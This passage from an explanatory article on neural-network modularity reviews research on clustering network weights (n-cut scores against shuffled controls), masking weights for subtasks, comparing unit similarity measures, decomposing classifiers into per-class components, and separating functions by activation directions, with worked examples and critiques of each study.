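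Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives the share of an average group's weight that leads outside it, which is easier to interpret. If a graph is divided into 12 equal groups and its links are unrelated to that division, about a twelfth of each group's weight stays inside and eleven-twelfths leads out, so the n-cut is about 11. An n-cut of 10.3 would mean that roughly 86% of an average group's weight leads outside, compared with 92% in the graph with no structure.

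Neural networks can score well below this baseline without having modules, because each layer connects only to its neighbours. For example, a network with four layers of equal width and identical weights can be split into its first two layers and its last two. Each group contains one full set of connections and shares a second set with the other group. Internal connections count twice, once from each end, so a third of each group's weight leads outside. The n-cut is therefore 0.67 instead of 1, even though the two groups are just the early and late stages of the calculation.

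In the 2020 paper, 200 networks with random starting weights all scored between 2.3 and 2.45 when divided into four groups, while the baseline for a network without structure is 3. Layering accounts for most of the difference. Cutting such a network in two after the first hidden layer, and then cutting each part in two at random, gives a score of roughly 2.4 under the usual assumptions about starting weights.

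The shuffles in step 4 remove this effect from the comparison because they change only which units each weight connects. They keep the layers, the number of links and the set of weight values in each layer.

### Finding the groups

The networks in the 2020 paper have 1,818 units, which can be divided into four groups in more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ ways, too many for any computer to try. Spectral clustering finds a good division without searching through them, and it works much like the flow of heat through Simon's building.

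Spectral clustering works as if each unit were a room, each link were a wall passing heat in proportion to the link's strength, and each room's heat capacity were the total strength of its links. It computes the *k* temperature patterns that fade most slowly. These are the eigenvectors of *D*⁻¹(*D* − *A*) with the smallest eigenvalues, where *A* is the table of link strengths and *D* is the diagonal matrix of each unit's total link strength. Each unit's temperatures in those patterns give it *k* coordinates, and the standard k-means algorithm then groups units with similar coordinates.

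Splitting the four-room building into two groups uses the two slowest patterns. In one, all the rooms have the same temperature, and in the other, rooms 1 and 2 are warmer than rooms 3 and 4. Rooms 1 and 2 are at the same temperature in both patterns, so they go in the same group. If all the walls are thin, two patterns tie as the second slowest, so the choice of pairs is arbitrary.

The procedure solves a simplified version of the problem, so it may miss the best division of a network. The same is true for the shuffled networks, so the comparison is still reasonably fair. The heat analogy is only a way to find groups, since signals in a neural network don't spread like heat.

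### What training did to small networks

The networks in the 2020 paper had four hidden layers of 256 units and about 400,000 weights. After 20 passes through the training images, the researchers continued training while pruning the network, permanently setting weights to zero until 90% of them were zero. They chose pruning partly because pressure to have few connections seems to produce modules in biology, as in the simulations of Clune and colleagues.

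They trained ten networks with dropout and ten without on each of three sets of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), and photographs of animals and vehicles converted to greyscale (CIFAR-10). They compared each network with 320 shuffles of its own weights.

| Images | Dropout | Mean n-cut, trained | Mean n-cut, shuffled | Weight leaving an average group | Networks scoring below all their shuffles |
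|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | No | 2.00 | 2.04 | 50% | 7 of 10 |
| Digits | Yes | 1.84 | 2.04 | 46% | 10 of 10 |
| Clothing | No | 1.88 | 1.99 | 47% | 10 of 10 |
| Clothing | Yes | 1.73 | 2.01 | 43% | 10 of 10 |
| Photographs | No | 2.06 | 2.00 | 52% | 1 of 10 |
| Photographs | Yes | 1.84 | 2.00 | 46% | 9 of 10 |

The clearest negative result came from networks trained on photographs without dropout. Five of the ten were less clusterable than every one of their shuffles. These networks classified only about 42% of new photographs correctly, but low accuracy doesn't explain the result, because the networks trained with dropout were no more accurate and nine of them were more clusterable than all their shuffles.

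Dropout made networks more clusterable on all three sets of images. The researchers had thought it might make them less clusterable by encouraging each unit to draw on many others, and they did not establish why it didn't.

Pruning had a larger effect than the table suggests. The networks started at 2.3 to 2.45, while the shuffled versions of the pruned networks scored about 2.0. Most of that fall must come from having fewer links and a different range of weight values, since shuffling preserves both and scrambles everything else. The arrangement of the weights accounts for about a tenth of the total fall from the starting score for the digits without dropout, and a little under half for clothing with dropout.

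A stricter control shuffled only the weights that survived pruning and left the zeros in place. Networks shuffled this way scored lower than networks with all their weights shuffled, so the pattern of removed connections helped to separate the groups. The trained networks scored lower still, so the sizes of the surviving weights also contributed.

### Clusters without a subject

To test whether gradient descent automatically produces clusters, the researchers trained networks on images of random pixels with random labels. The networks learned nothing from 60,000 such images, and after pruning they were no more clusterable than their shuffles. Training fifty times as long gave an ambiguous result. One of the 10 networks trained without dropout and three of the 10 trained with it were more clusterable than all their shuffles.

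When trained on only 3,000 random images, networks without dropout could memorise the labels. All ten had lower n-cuts than all their shuffles, and their mean n-cut was 1.88, the same as for networks trained on images of clothing without dropout. Networks with dropout failed to memorise the labels, and their n-cuts were close to those of their shuffles.

The 2020 paper concludes that clusterability is a by-product of learning or memorising. Memorising random labels involves no natural sub-tasks, such as recognising sleeves or collars, for a group of units to perform. A network can therefore be as clusterable as one that recognises clothing without its groups corresponding to anything a person could name, so finding the clusters may not help anyone inspect it. Clune and colleagues' evolved networks likewise became more modular on a task with no natural division.

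### Convolutional networks

The 2021 version extended the method to convolutional networks, treating each channel as a unit. Filan and colleagues examined small convolutional networks, VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, and several larger models trained on ImageNet, which contains over a million labelled photographs. They compared each ImageNet model with 100 shuffled versions of itself. Across the study, trained networks were typically more clusterable than networks with random starting weights, and often more so than random networks with the same distribution of weights.

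"Often" leaves room for exceptions, and the second comparison is more demanding because training can change the distribution of weights without arranging them into groups. The number of shuffles also limits how strong the evidence about any one model can be. A model with randomly arranged weights would still look more clustered than all 100 of its shuffles about once in 101 tries, so testing several models will occasionally produce a false positive.

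These are early results on models that are small or old by current standards. The fully connected networks have several thousand times fewer weights than a modest language model, and none of the networks is a transformer.

### Better than chance is not enough

A comparison with shuffles can show that a network's weights have some group structure, but an inspector also needs to know how much. For example, seven of the ten digit networks without dropout beat all 320 shuffles, yet their average score was only 2% lower than the shuffles' average. The 2020 paper describes its trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

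Even in the most clusterable condition, clothing with dropout, 43% of an average group's weight led outside it. The four-room building would match that share if its thick walls had a coupling of about 0.75, against 1 for the thin ones. Differences within a pair would then fade at a rate of 2 and differences between the pairs at 1.5, which is too close for anyone to study one pair separately. The comparison is only a rough guide, but 43% is far from the weak interaction Simon had in mind.

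Smaller groups would be easier to understand, but they are less separate. Four groups drawn from 1,818 units have up to about 450 units each, which is a lot for a person to understand. When the researchers divided the same clothing networks into ten groups, the average n-cut was 6.46, so 65% of an average group's weight led outside the group.

Finding clusters in a trained network does not make them more independent. *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (2025) considered clustering by weights and by gradients, and reports that neither helped with modularity across clusters.

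The 2020 paper warns that people might mistake limited transparency for great transparency and feel falsely assured that a system is safe. It reports that the work gave almost no understanding of what particular modules did and could not yet be used to infer any aspect of a network's behaviour. A preliminary check disabled the part of each group that lay in a single layer of one clothing network. Some of these parts mattered more than random sets of the same size, but many were too small to count or had little practical effect. A follow-up, *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, combines the clustering with statistical tests of whether groups perform sub-tasks.

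### When a low score misleads

A network can have an n-cut near zero even when its groups are very unequal in size. Suppose pruning leaves a network of 1,000 units in which eleven pairs are isolated, with each unit connected only to its partner, and the other 978 units are densely connected to one another. If each pair is a group and the 978 units are the twelfth, no weight leads out of any group. The n-cut is then exactly 0, but an inspector would still have to deal with 98% of the network as one piece.

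The n-cut penalises most small groups. A single unit makes a bad group because all its weight leads outside, which adds a full 1 to the score. But the n-cut doesn't penalise a fragment that is already almost disconnected, as can happen after heavy pruning. The 2020 researchers ignored units that had lost all their connections, partly to keep the clustering stable, but this doesn't remove isolated pairs. Anyone reporting an n-cut should therefore also report the group sizes.

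The score can also change when the network's behaviour doesn't. If an engineer multiplies a ReLU unit's bias and all its incoming weights by 10, and divides its outgoing weights by 10, the network gives the same outputs. But the unit's links to the previous layer become a hundred times stronger relative to its links to the next layer, so the clustering may put it in a different group. Training is unlikely to produce such an extreme imbalance, but smaller ones could affect the score.

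A larger limitation is that the method ignores activations. A weight of 3 from a unit that is never active adds nothing to the next unit's sum, while a weight of 0.5 from a unit with an activation of 20 adds 10, yet the graph shows the first link as six times stronger. Taking absolute values causes a similar problem. Links of +1 and −1 into the same unit cancel out if the units they come from are always equally active, but the n-cut counts them as a total strength of 2.

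One advantage of ignoring activations is that the result doesn't depend on the choice of test inputs. A method that uses activations can miss a connection if the test set lacks the right image, such as a runway without a hangar. But the weights alone aren't enough to tell whether the connection has anything to do with hangars.

Lange and colleagues question whether to look for sparse links between groups. They argue that structural modularity is useful only insofar as it supports distinct functions, and that strict structural boundaries may be counterproductive because distinct functions often have to share information. Looking for sparse links is like judging two program modules by how much data passes between them. Parnas's Line Storage module would do badly by that standard because other modules constantly call it to get characters, even though its interface hides everything that someone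 inspecting those modules doesn't need.

### Clustering a transformer

Transformers need a different kind of graph, because their components exchange information mainly through the residual stream, not through direct connections. One alternative is to cluster units within a single layer. *Modularity in Transformers* (Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman, 2024) grouped the units in each MLP layer by the similarity of their incoming weights, with 96 equal groups per layer in an image model and 128 in the language model Mistral 7B. Units in the same group respond to similar patterns in the stream, but they aren't connected to one another, so the groups are not modules in the sense that n-cut measures.

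Pochinkov and colleagues also identified the units most relevant to particular kinds of image or text, by comparing each unit's activity on those inputs with its activity on a broader set. The groups matched these units better in early and late layers than in the middle. But when the researchers repeated the selection on an untrained copy of each model, with random weights, the units selected for different subjects overlapped in a partly similar pattern. Similar inputs produce similar activity even in a random network, so some of the apparent specialisation reflects the inputs rather than learning. It is hard to say how much, because the researchers used only one random copy of each model.

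Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, calculated how strongly every component could influence every later one through the residual stream. If the matrix *W* describes what one component writes and *R* describes what another reads, the coupling between them is

*C* = ‖*RW*‖ / (‖*R*‖ ‖*W*‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. *C* is between 0 and 1, and is high when the first component writes mainly in directions that the second reads. For two MLP units, it is just the absolute cosine of the angle between the direction one writes and the direction the other reads. If the directions are random, *C*² averages 1/*d*, where *d* is the width of the stream. In GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 with a stream of width 768, that makes *C* about 0.036.

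Training moves most pairs of heads far above or below this chance level. One head's output can affect another head through three channels, two of which influence where the second head attends and one what it copies. In one of the two attention channels in GPT-2 small, 55% of pairs were coupled well above chance and 34% well below it, compared with 2% each in an untrained model. In the pairs below chance, training has made the heads' directions overlap less than random ones would. In two models of another family, Pythia, strong couplings appeared within the first thousand steps of training, while most of the below-chance coupling developed later.

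To find groups of heads, Wang kept only the 1,051 of 28,512 couplings that stood out from others of the same kind over the same distance. The Louvain algorithm, which looks for the division with the highest modularity score *Q*, then found five communities with a *Q* of 0.283. Each spans at least eight of the model's twelve layers, so the communities don't just separate early stages from late ones.

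A *Q* of 0.283 is weak evidence of modularity on its own, because a standard approximation gives about 0.27 for a random graph with the same number of heads and links. The algorithm picks the best division it can find, and even in a random graph some division always looks better than average. *Q* also covers only the couplings Wang kept. Leaving out 96% of the channels removes the many weak links that could together have a strong influence, as the ducts do in the larger building.

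Louvain also has a problem with layered networks. According to *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025), the algorithm compares each link with what would be expected if any two units could connect, but units in an ordinary fully connected network connect only to adjacent layers. Louvain therefore tends to split real modules into pieces, and few of the modules it finds run through the whole network. This should matter less for Wang's heads, because a head in GPT-2 small can be linked to any head outside its own layer, which excludes only 11 of the other 143.

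The communities look more meaningful when tested by ablation. One community contained all five heads that Wang had separately identified as the main induction heads, which let the model copy whatever followed an earlier appearance of the current token. Wang replaced the output of every head in that community with its average and measured how much of the model's copying ability disappeared. As a control, Wang did the same to random sets with the same number of heads in each layer.

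| Model | Heads in the community | Copying lost | Copying lost with random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 94.7% | 2.9% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 93.4% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 108.5% | 20.3% |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 32 of 144 | 101.3% | 97.1% |

(A loss above 100% means that the model predicted repeated text worse than text it was seeing for the first time.)

The first two rows are the best evidence so far that groups found from a transformer's weights can match something the model does. In GPT-2 small, removing only the five induction heads reduced copying by 60.8%, and removing only the community's other 25 heads reduced it by 72.9%, so the ability is spread over the community with some duplication. The GPT-Neo result isn't specific to the group removed, since removing almost any 32 heads did nearly as much damage. In Pythia-2.8B, the community had grown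 to 443 of 1,024 heads, too many to be a small part that someone could study separately.

Wang ablated only the community whose function was already known, so the experiment doesn't show what the other four do, or whether each can work without the rest. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (2025) links parts of language models to a range of cognitive skills, again using Louvain to find communities. It suggests that language models relate structure to function differently from the human brain, where particular types of skill tend to be localised in distinct regions.

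## Looking for separate functions by masking and removing parts

Clustering starts from a network's connections and doesn't show what each group does. Researchers can instead choose an ability and then look for the parts of the network it needs. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, did this with individual weights. They chose weights over units because a unit may do little more than pass signals along, so two computations can share it while using different weights.

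### Learning which weights a task needs

The method starts from a trained network and freezes its weights. Suppose the network can both add and multiply, and the researchers want the part that adds. Using only examples of addition, they train a mask, which keeps some weights and sets the others to zero. Each weight *i* has an adjustable number *l*ᵢ, and the probability of keeping the weight is 1/(1 + e^(−*l*ᵢ)), which starts at 0.9. At each step, the procedure draws several masks at random from these probabilities, runs the masked network, and adjusts the numbers to reduce

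loss on the subtask + α Σᵢ *l*ᵢ

The second term pushes all the numbers down, with a strength set by α, so a weight stays only if performance on the subtask drops enough without it. At the end, the researchers keep every weight whose probability is above one half.

They made the mask all-or-nothing because a mask that could also rescale weights might change what the network computes. But even removing weights can create an ability the original network lacked. Suppose a unit receives the same number by two routes, with weights of 1 and −1, so its sum is always zero. If a mask removes the weight of −1, the unit passes the number on. A masked network that adds correctly is therefore only weak evidence that the original used those weights to add.

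A better test is to invert the mask, which removes exactly the weights the mask had kept. If the network can then no longer add, it needed at least some of those weights. Inversion works only when two subtasks use separate weights, because it also removes any weights they share.

### Two operations and two adders

In one experiment, Csordás and colleagues had networks add or multiply two-digit numbers and give the last two digits of the answer. Both operations used the same input and output units, and an extra input specified which one to perform. They tested a feedforward network, which passes each input through its layers once, and an LSTM, which works over several time steps and keeps a memory between them.

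In both, the masks for addition and multiplication shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the layers between. The researchers measured overlap as the number of weights that both operations need, divided by the number that either needs. When the masks differ in size, this measure can make them look more separate than they are. Multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition, so if addition used 100 weights and multiplication used the same 100 plus 280 others, the overlap would be 100/380, or 26%. The researchers therefore also divided the number of shared weights by the size of the smaller mask, which would give 100% here.

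When asked for the operation that a mask had not kept, the feedforward network tended to perform the other operation instead. With the addition mask in place, for example, it would answer 15 when asked for 12 × 3. The LSTM tended to give invalid answers, which suggests that its two operations were more intertwined.

Another experiment tested whether networks reuse weights when computing two sums, *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, each with its own input and output units. A programmer would write one function for addition and call it twice. A feedforward network can't use the same weights for both sums at once, so the researchers ran it separately for each sum, with the other pair of inputs set to zero. The table gives the average accuracy over ten runs. Guessing would be right 1% of the time.

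| Weights in use | Feedforward, *a* + *b* | Feedforward, *c* + *d* | LSTM, *a* + *b* | LSTM, *c* + *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the mask for *a* + *b* | 100% | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| All except the mask for *a* + *b* | 20% | 94% | 2% | 100% |
| Only the mask for *c* + *d* | 1% | 100% | 1% | 100% |
| All except the mask for *c* + *d* | 92% | 21% | 99% | 2% |

Removing the weights in either mask destroyed most of one ability and left the other nearly intact, which is a double dissociation. The masks had few weights in common, so each network had learned addition twice. The separation was cleaner in the LSTM. The feedforward network still got 20% of the first sums right without the weights in their mask, so other weights must have contributed to them. The penalty on *l*ᵢ makes such omissions likely, because it removes from the mask any weight that the network uses but could do without.

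Csordás and colleagues concluded that networks tend to form specialised parts but not to reuse them. Whether two operations shared weights depended more on where their inputs and outputs were than on how similar the operations were. They suggest that reuse is hard to learn because the same weights must both carry data and transform it. To use one adder for both sums, a network would have to bring *c* and *d* to it in the same form as *a* and *b*, then send their sum to a different output.

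Duplication makes more work for an inspector. Someone who has checked *a* + *b* on all 10,000 pairs of two-digit numbers still has to check *c* + *d* separately. If both sums used a single shared adder, the inspector could check the addition once and then check only how the numbers reach the adder and where the answer goes.

The researchers also tried a case where reuse should have been easy. They trained a network on a series of tasks that used the same handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order for each task. If the first layer undid the shuffle, the rest of the network could be the same for every task. The researchers reset the first layer for each task to make this possible, but froze the other weights that earlier tasks had used. The network still used mostly new weights for each task until it ran out of free ones. It shared many more weights in the later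 layers when the researchers started each new mask with a high probability of keeping the old weights (about 0.88, against 0.27 for unused ones), so reuse was possible, but training alone didn't lead to much of it.

### Rules and particular cases

Reuse matters most when a network meets a new combination of familiar elements. The SCAN dataset tests this with commands such as "jump twice", which the network must translate into two jump actions. Csordás and colleagues trained an LSTM and a transformer on all kinds of command, so that both could handle every combination. They then trained masks on restricted sets, including one where "jump" appeared only by itself while other verbs appeared in combinations. The masked networks did much worse on the combinations missing from those sets. In the LSTM, the mask had removed almost half of the weights leading to the jump output.

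The researchers found a similar drop when they trained masks on easy mathematics problems and tested them on hard ones. They inferred that the networks had learned weights for particular combinations instead of general rules.

This inference may be too strong. A network with one general mechanism for "twice" would still need connections that carry "jump" to it. If "jump" appears only by itself in the restricted set, no example needs those connections, so the penalty removes them. The experiment shows that "jump twice" needs some weights that "jump" and "walk twice" don't, but those weights could be either a separate mechanism for jumping or a few connections to a shared mechanism.

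For image classifiers, the researchers trained one mask on all ten classes of the CIFAR-10 photographs and ten more that each left out a different class. They kept the connections to the missing class's output, so any damage had to come from earlier layers. Accuracy fell sharply on the missing class and only slightly on the others. Without the weights specific to aeroplanes, networks mistook aeroplanes for birds and ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds. The result is surprising because people usually think these networks rely on features that many classes share.

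Researchers choose a subtask before they look for the weights that perform it, so they know what each mask is meant to isolate. This gives them a record of purpose that a trained network otherwise lacks, but only for subtasks that someone has thought of and can collect examples for. If a network relied on hangars to recognise runways, an inspector who trained a mask on runway images would keep the weights that respond to hangars and label the whole set "runway".

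### Comparing clusters with random groups

Clustering doesn't require choosing a subtask first, so it could in principle find groups of units whose function nobody had anticipated. In *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Casper and colleagues (2022) developed a way to screen such groups for importance, meaning how much the network's performance depends on a group, and coherence, meaning how consistently the group's units are associated with the same features. They compared each group with random groups of the same size and found that clustering, even from weights alone, could pick out unusually important and coherent groups.

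The random groups are necessary because removing almost any large set of units does some damage. Suppose a layer of 100 units contains ten copies of a detector for closed loops, and one copy is enough. A random group of ten units contains one copy on average, so removing the group seldom matters. Removing a cluster that contains all ten copies makes the network unable to detect loops.

But a group can be more important than random groups without having a separate function. If removing random groups lowers a digit classifier's accuracy by one percentage point on average, and removing a cluster lowers it by three points on every digit, the cluster is important but nothing suggests that it is specialised. Coherence is a useful second check, although units that respond to the same feature may still contribute to different functions. Neither measure shows that the rest of the network works normally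 without the group, which the inverted masks did show for the two sums. These tests are most useful for choosing which groups an inspector should study first.

### Grouping units by what drives them or by what they change

Whether the units in a group do the same thing depends on how an analyst compares them. Lange and colleagues compared units in the same layer in four ways. Two of the comparisons, which they call upstream, are based on how inputs affect the units. The other two, which they call downstream, are based on how the units affect the output.

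| Measure | Type | Two units are similar if |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance | Upstream | their activations rise and fall together across inputs |
| Input sensitivity | Upstream | the same small changes to an input affect both |
| Output sensitivity | Downstream | changing either one affects the same outputs |
| Loss Hessian | Downstream | the effect on the loss of changing one depends on the value of the other |

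The loss Hessian, for example, is the size of the average of ∂²*L*/∂*h*ᵢ∂*h*ⱼ over the inputs, where *h*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ are the activations of the two units. Each measure also has a version that adjusts for units with unusually large values, so there are eight in all.

The next step is to find the division into groups with the highest modularity score *Q*. Evolution researchers applied this score to connections, but here it applies to similarities:

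*Q* = Σ_g (*e*_g − *a*_g²)

For each group *g*, *e*_g is the share of all similarity that lies between two members of the group, and *a*_g is the share credited to its members when each pair's similarity is split equally between its two units. If similarity were spread without regard to the groups, about *a*_g² of it would fall inside group *g*, so *Q* measures how far the similarity within groups exceeds that level.

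For example, four units might have a similarity of 0.3 between units 1 and 2 and between units 3 and 4, and 0.1 for each of the other four pairs. The total is 1.0, of which 0.6 lies inside the two groups. Each group has half of the total, so *Q* = 0.6 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.1. If the similarity inside each group rises to 0.9, the groups contain 1.8 of the total similarity of 2.2, or 82%, and *Q* rises to 0.32.

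Lange and colleagues trained 270 small networks, each with two hidden layers of 64 units, on handwritten digits. They varied the weight decay, the penalty on absolute weights and the dropout, and discarded 21 networks that got less than 80% of new digits right. Dropout raised *Q* more than the other two methods did, especially by the upstream measures, although they had expected it to lower *Q* by spreading each function over many units.

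Dropout hardly changed the number of groups, which was rarely above six. It raised *Q* by making the units within a group behave like near-copies of one another, as in the four-unit example when their similarity rises from 0.3 to 0.9. *Q* triples in that example, although the groups become no less similar to each other and no new function appears. Lange and colleagues say that this kind of increase has little to do with what people usually mean by a module. They also think it may explain why dropout made Filan and colleagues' networks more clusterable.

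They had also expected the eight measures to produce similar groups. The upstream measures mostly agreed with one another, and so did the downstream ones, but the two types agreed little with each other. Training reduced this disagreement only slightly. Much of the agreement among the downstream measures was already present in untrained networks, so it can't be evidence of anything the networks learned.

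The disagreement could arise because what a unit responds to does not determine how it affects the output. Two units might both respond to a closed loop at the top of a digit, but one might raise the score for 9 while the other lowers the score for 7. A third unit might respond to a straight tail and raise the score for 9, so it has the same effect as the first but a different cause.

Inspectors need both kinds of information to predict what the network will do with a given input. Upstream groups help them work out which inputs will activate a unit, and downstream groups what will happen when it is active. A software contract likewise covers both inputs and outputs. If the units in a group are alike on only one side, an inspector can summarise that side for the whole group but must describe the other side unit by unit.

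Suppose the runway network has some units that respond to runways and others that respond to hangars, and both kinds make it more likely to mark a runway. Output sensitivity would group them together because they have the same effect, and so would covariance, because the training images always show both objects. Input sensitivity could separate them, since changing the hangar's pixels affects only the hangar units. An inspector looking for false cues would therefore start with input sensitivity, then use a downstream measure or an ablation to check whether the hangar units affect the result.

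These experiments covered only small networks on one simple task, which may not have a natural modular solution. *Q* also comes from the study of random connections, and Lange and colleagues note that its estimate of the level expected by chance may not suit similarities between units.

### A standard for splitting a classifier

None of these methods sets a threshold for counting a network as divisible. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, propose one for classifiers, networks that assign each input to one of a fixed list of classes. They divide the classifier into one component per class, combine the components' answers, and compare the result with the original.

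Researchers usually judge such divisions by whether test accuracy stays the same. For example, Ngo, Hassan and colleagues (2024) report that their method, MODA, produces modules with up to 37 times less overlap in weights than the best existing methods, while preserving the original model's accuracy. Lee and colleagues consider accuracy too weak a standard, because two models can be equally accurate and still give different answers.

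A classifier might get 900 of 1,000 test inputs right. If a version divided into components changes 40 answers, correcting 20 mistakes and introducing 20 new ones, its accuracy is still 90%. But if all 40 changes fall among the 200 inputs that were hardest for the original to classify, the two models disagree on a fifth of those inputs. Anyone who used the components to predict the original's decisions on them would often be wrong, and comparing the models' accuracy would not reveal the problem.

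Lee and colleagues therefore measure agreement near the decision boundary, where a small change to an input can change the answer. A division passes if it meets three conditions:

- *Agreement.* Near the boundary, the combined components disagree with the original on at most 10% of inputs.
- *Limited overlap.* For any two components, the number of units in both, divided by the number in either, is at most 0.5.
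- *Smaller size.* Each component uses at most 70% of the original's units.

Without the conditions on overlap and size, a division into complete copies of the original would pass. Lee and colleagues call the three conditions a contract, like those between software modules, but they check it on samples of inputs and don't prove that it always holds.

Distance to the boundary is hard to calculate, so they use the margin, the gap between the network's highest and second-highest scores. They count the 20% of inputs with the smallest margins as near the boundary. This is only an approximation, because an input with a margin of 4 can be closer to the boundary than one with a margin of 1 if the scores change steeply around the first input and hardly change around the second.

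Their procedure, called SAVED, has four steps:

1. Make one component for each class. It gives the original's score for that class and the highest score among the other classes. At this point every component is still the whole network.
2. Create inputs close to the boundary. The procedure alters an input until its class changes, then repeatedly tries the midpoint between an input with the old class and one with the new. Ten such steps reduce the distance between them about a thousandfold.
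3. For each component, learn a mask that removes units while preserving its decisions, especially on the inputs near the boundary. The weights stay frozen, as in Csordás and colleagues' method, but the mask removes whole units (or channels) and aims to remove half of them.
4. Combine the components by choosing the class whose component gives it the highest score, and check the three conditions.

### One pass in four

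Lee and colleagues applied the procedure to BERT-small, a small transformer that classifies text, on two tasks. On DBPedia-14, which has 14 classes, the components classified 5.2% of inputs near the boundary differently from the original, or 6.4% allowing for sampling error. The largest overlap between two components was 0.36, and every component had lost half its units, so the division passed. On AG News, which sorts news stories into four classes, the overlap and size were acceptable, but the components differed from the original on 21% of inputs near the boundary, so the division failed.

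Lee and colleagues also tried two image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a convolutional network called ResNet-34 and a vision transformer called DeiT-small. Both failed in every configuration, because the masks either changed too many decisions or gave all the components nearly the same parts. They report no disagreement figures for either model.

The abstract says that language transformers "largely preserve semantic boundaries", but they succeeded on only one of two tasks. Lee and colleagues suggest that language models keep the information for different classes in separate places, while vision models spread it over many shared features. This explanation fits poorly with the result on AG News, another language task, where the same kind of model failed. The tasks differ in subject matter and number of classes as well as in whether they use text or images, so the experiments can't isolate the cause.

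The image results are compatible with those of Csordás and colleagues, who found weights specific to single classes in convolutional networks trained on the same photographs. A network can use some weights only for one class and still recognise that class mostly from shared features. Removing the exclusive weights would then impair recognition of only that class, but a component that lacked most of the shared features couldn't recognise it.

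On DBPedia-14, Lee and colleagues compared their masks with other ways of removing half of the network:

| Method | Disagreement near the boundary | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|
| SAVED masks, all units starting equal | 5.2% | 0.36 |
| SAVED masks, favouring units with large weights at the start | 12.7% | 0.92 |
| Wanda, removing single weights | 1.0% | 0.99 |
| Wanda, removing whole units | 38.0% | 0.99 |
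| Removing units whose activity is least informative about the class | 34.9% | 0.87 |

Wanda, a standard method for making networks smaller, keeps weights that are large and receive strong activations. It preserved the decisions best when it removed single weights, so a test that measured only agreement would have ranked it first. But its 14 components were almost the same network.

The successful components have an overlap of 0.36, which makes them about as distinct as random halves of the network. Two random halves have a quarter of the network's units in common and cover three-quarters between them, which gives an overlap of 0.33. Components of that size couldn't be much more distinct. If each of 14 components keeps half of the units, the average unit belongs to seven of them, so the average overlap must be at least 0.30. Keeping the right half still matters, as the 38% disagreement for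 Wanda's whole-unit version shows. But someone who studied one component would be looking at half the network, and about half of those units would also belong to any other component.

The pass also applies only to the components as a group. The best component disagreed with the original's decisions about its own class on 1.7% of inputs near the boundary, but the worst did so on 51%. Because the procedure chooses the highest score, the other components can compensate for a bad one well enough to preserve the final answer. But an inspector who studied the worst component alone would get a badly distorted idea of how the original handles that class in difficult cases. This component does not meet the condition that a part behave in the whole much as it does alone.

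### Whether smaller components make proof easier

One reason to split a classifier is to make formal verification easier, which means proving that a network behaves correctly for every input in some range. Some verification methods treat each ReLU unit as either on or off, so in the worst case the number of combinations doubles with every unit. A network of 40 units has about a trillion combinations, while a component of 20 units has about a million, and 14 such components have about 15 million in total. Splitting could therefore save a lot of computation even if the components overlapped heavily.

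Lee and colleagues say in their introduction that splitting makes verification significantly more scalable, but they report no timings and leave the connection to future work in their conclusion. Their reasoning also has a gap, because a proof about the components applies to the original only on inputs where the components and the original agree. Even the successful division disagreed on 5.2% of inputs near the boundary, where proofs are most needed. Engineers could avoid this problem by deploying the divided version instead of the original.

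Verification can also use local checks without finding components for separate classes. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* describes CoVeNN, a framework meant to reduce the large amounts of memory that verification needs. It splits the proof into smaller problems, linked by assumptions that it refines step by step. Someone could prove a property this way without knowing what any part of the network is for.

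Successfully dividing a classifier doesn't establish that a text-generating model can be divided in the same way. BERT-small chose among at most 14 classes in these tests, while a language model typically chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, so one component per choice would be impractical. Small disagreements would also accumulate over a passage. If a divided model chose a different token from the original 1% of the time, the two would produce the same 200-token passage in only about 13% of cases, and after the first difference they would be continuing different texts.

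## Modules as directions rather than groups of units

Clustering and masking are ways to find modules among units and weights. If every unit in a layer contributes to two functions, no grouping of the units can separate the two functions, but they may still be independent. Each may use its own direction in the layer's activations, and an analyst can find such directions by measuring activity along different axes.

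### Two functions in two units

Suppose a layer has two units, and later layers use them to recover two numbers, *a* for one function and *b* for another. Training has arrived at this arrangement:

unit 1 = 0.8*a* − 0.6*b*

unit 2 = 0.6*a* + 0.8*b*

When *a* is 10 and *b* is 5, the activations are 5 and 10. Later layers recover *a* as 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 10 = 10, and *b* as −0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 5. Setting unit 1 to zero changes the recovered values to 6 and 8, while setting only unit 2 to zero changes them to 4 and −3. Each ablation damages both functions, so the two look inseparable.

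But *a* and *b* lie along two perpendicular directions, the original axes rotated by about 37 degrees. Removing all activity along *a*'s direction leaves activations of −3 and 4, from which later layers recover 0 for *a* and the correct 5 for *b*. Removing activity along *b*'s direction does the reverse, so ablating directions reveals a double dissociation that ablating whole units would not.

Rotation fails if the two directions are not at right angles. Suppose unit 1 holds *a* + 0.6*b* and unit 2 holds 0.8*b*, so the directions are 53 degrees apart. With the same *a* and *b*, the activations are 13 and 4, and later layers recover *a* as 13 − 0.75 × 4 = 10. Setting unit 2 to zero removes *b* but changes *a* to 13, and no other pair of perpendicular axes allows each quantity to be removed without changing the other. A more general linear map can do this by converting the activations into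 *a* and *b*, setting one to zero, and converting back.

However, a map that separates directions lying close together has to stretch some directions much more than others. The ratio of the greatest stretch to the least is the map's condition number, which is 2 for directions 53 degrees apart and about 115 for directions one degree apart. When this ratio is large, small errors in the activations can become large errors in *a* and *b*. Without a limit on the condition number, a linear map could separate any two directions that differ at all. But no invertible map can undo superposition, because five features in two dimensions, for example, can't each have an independent direction.

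### Three nested levels

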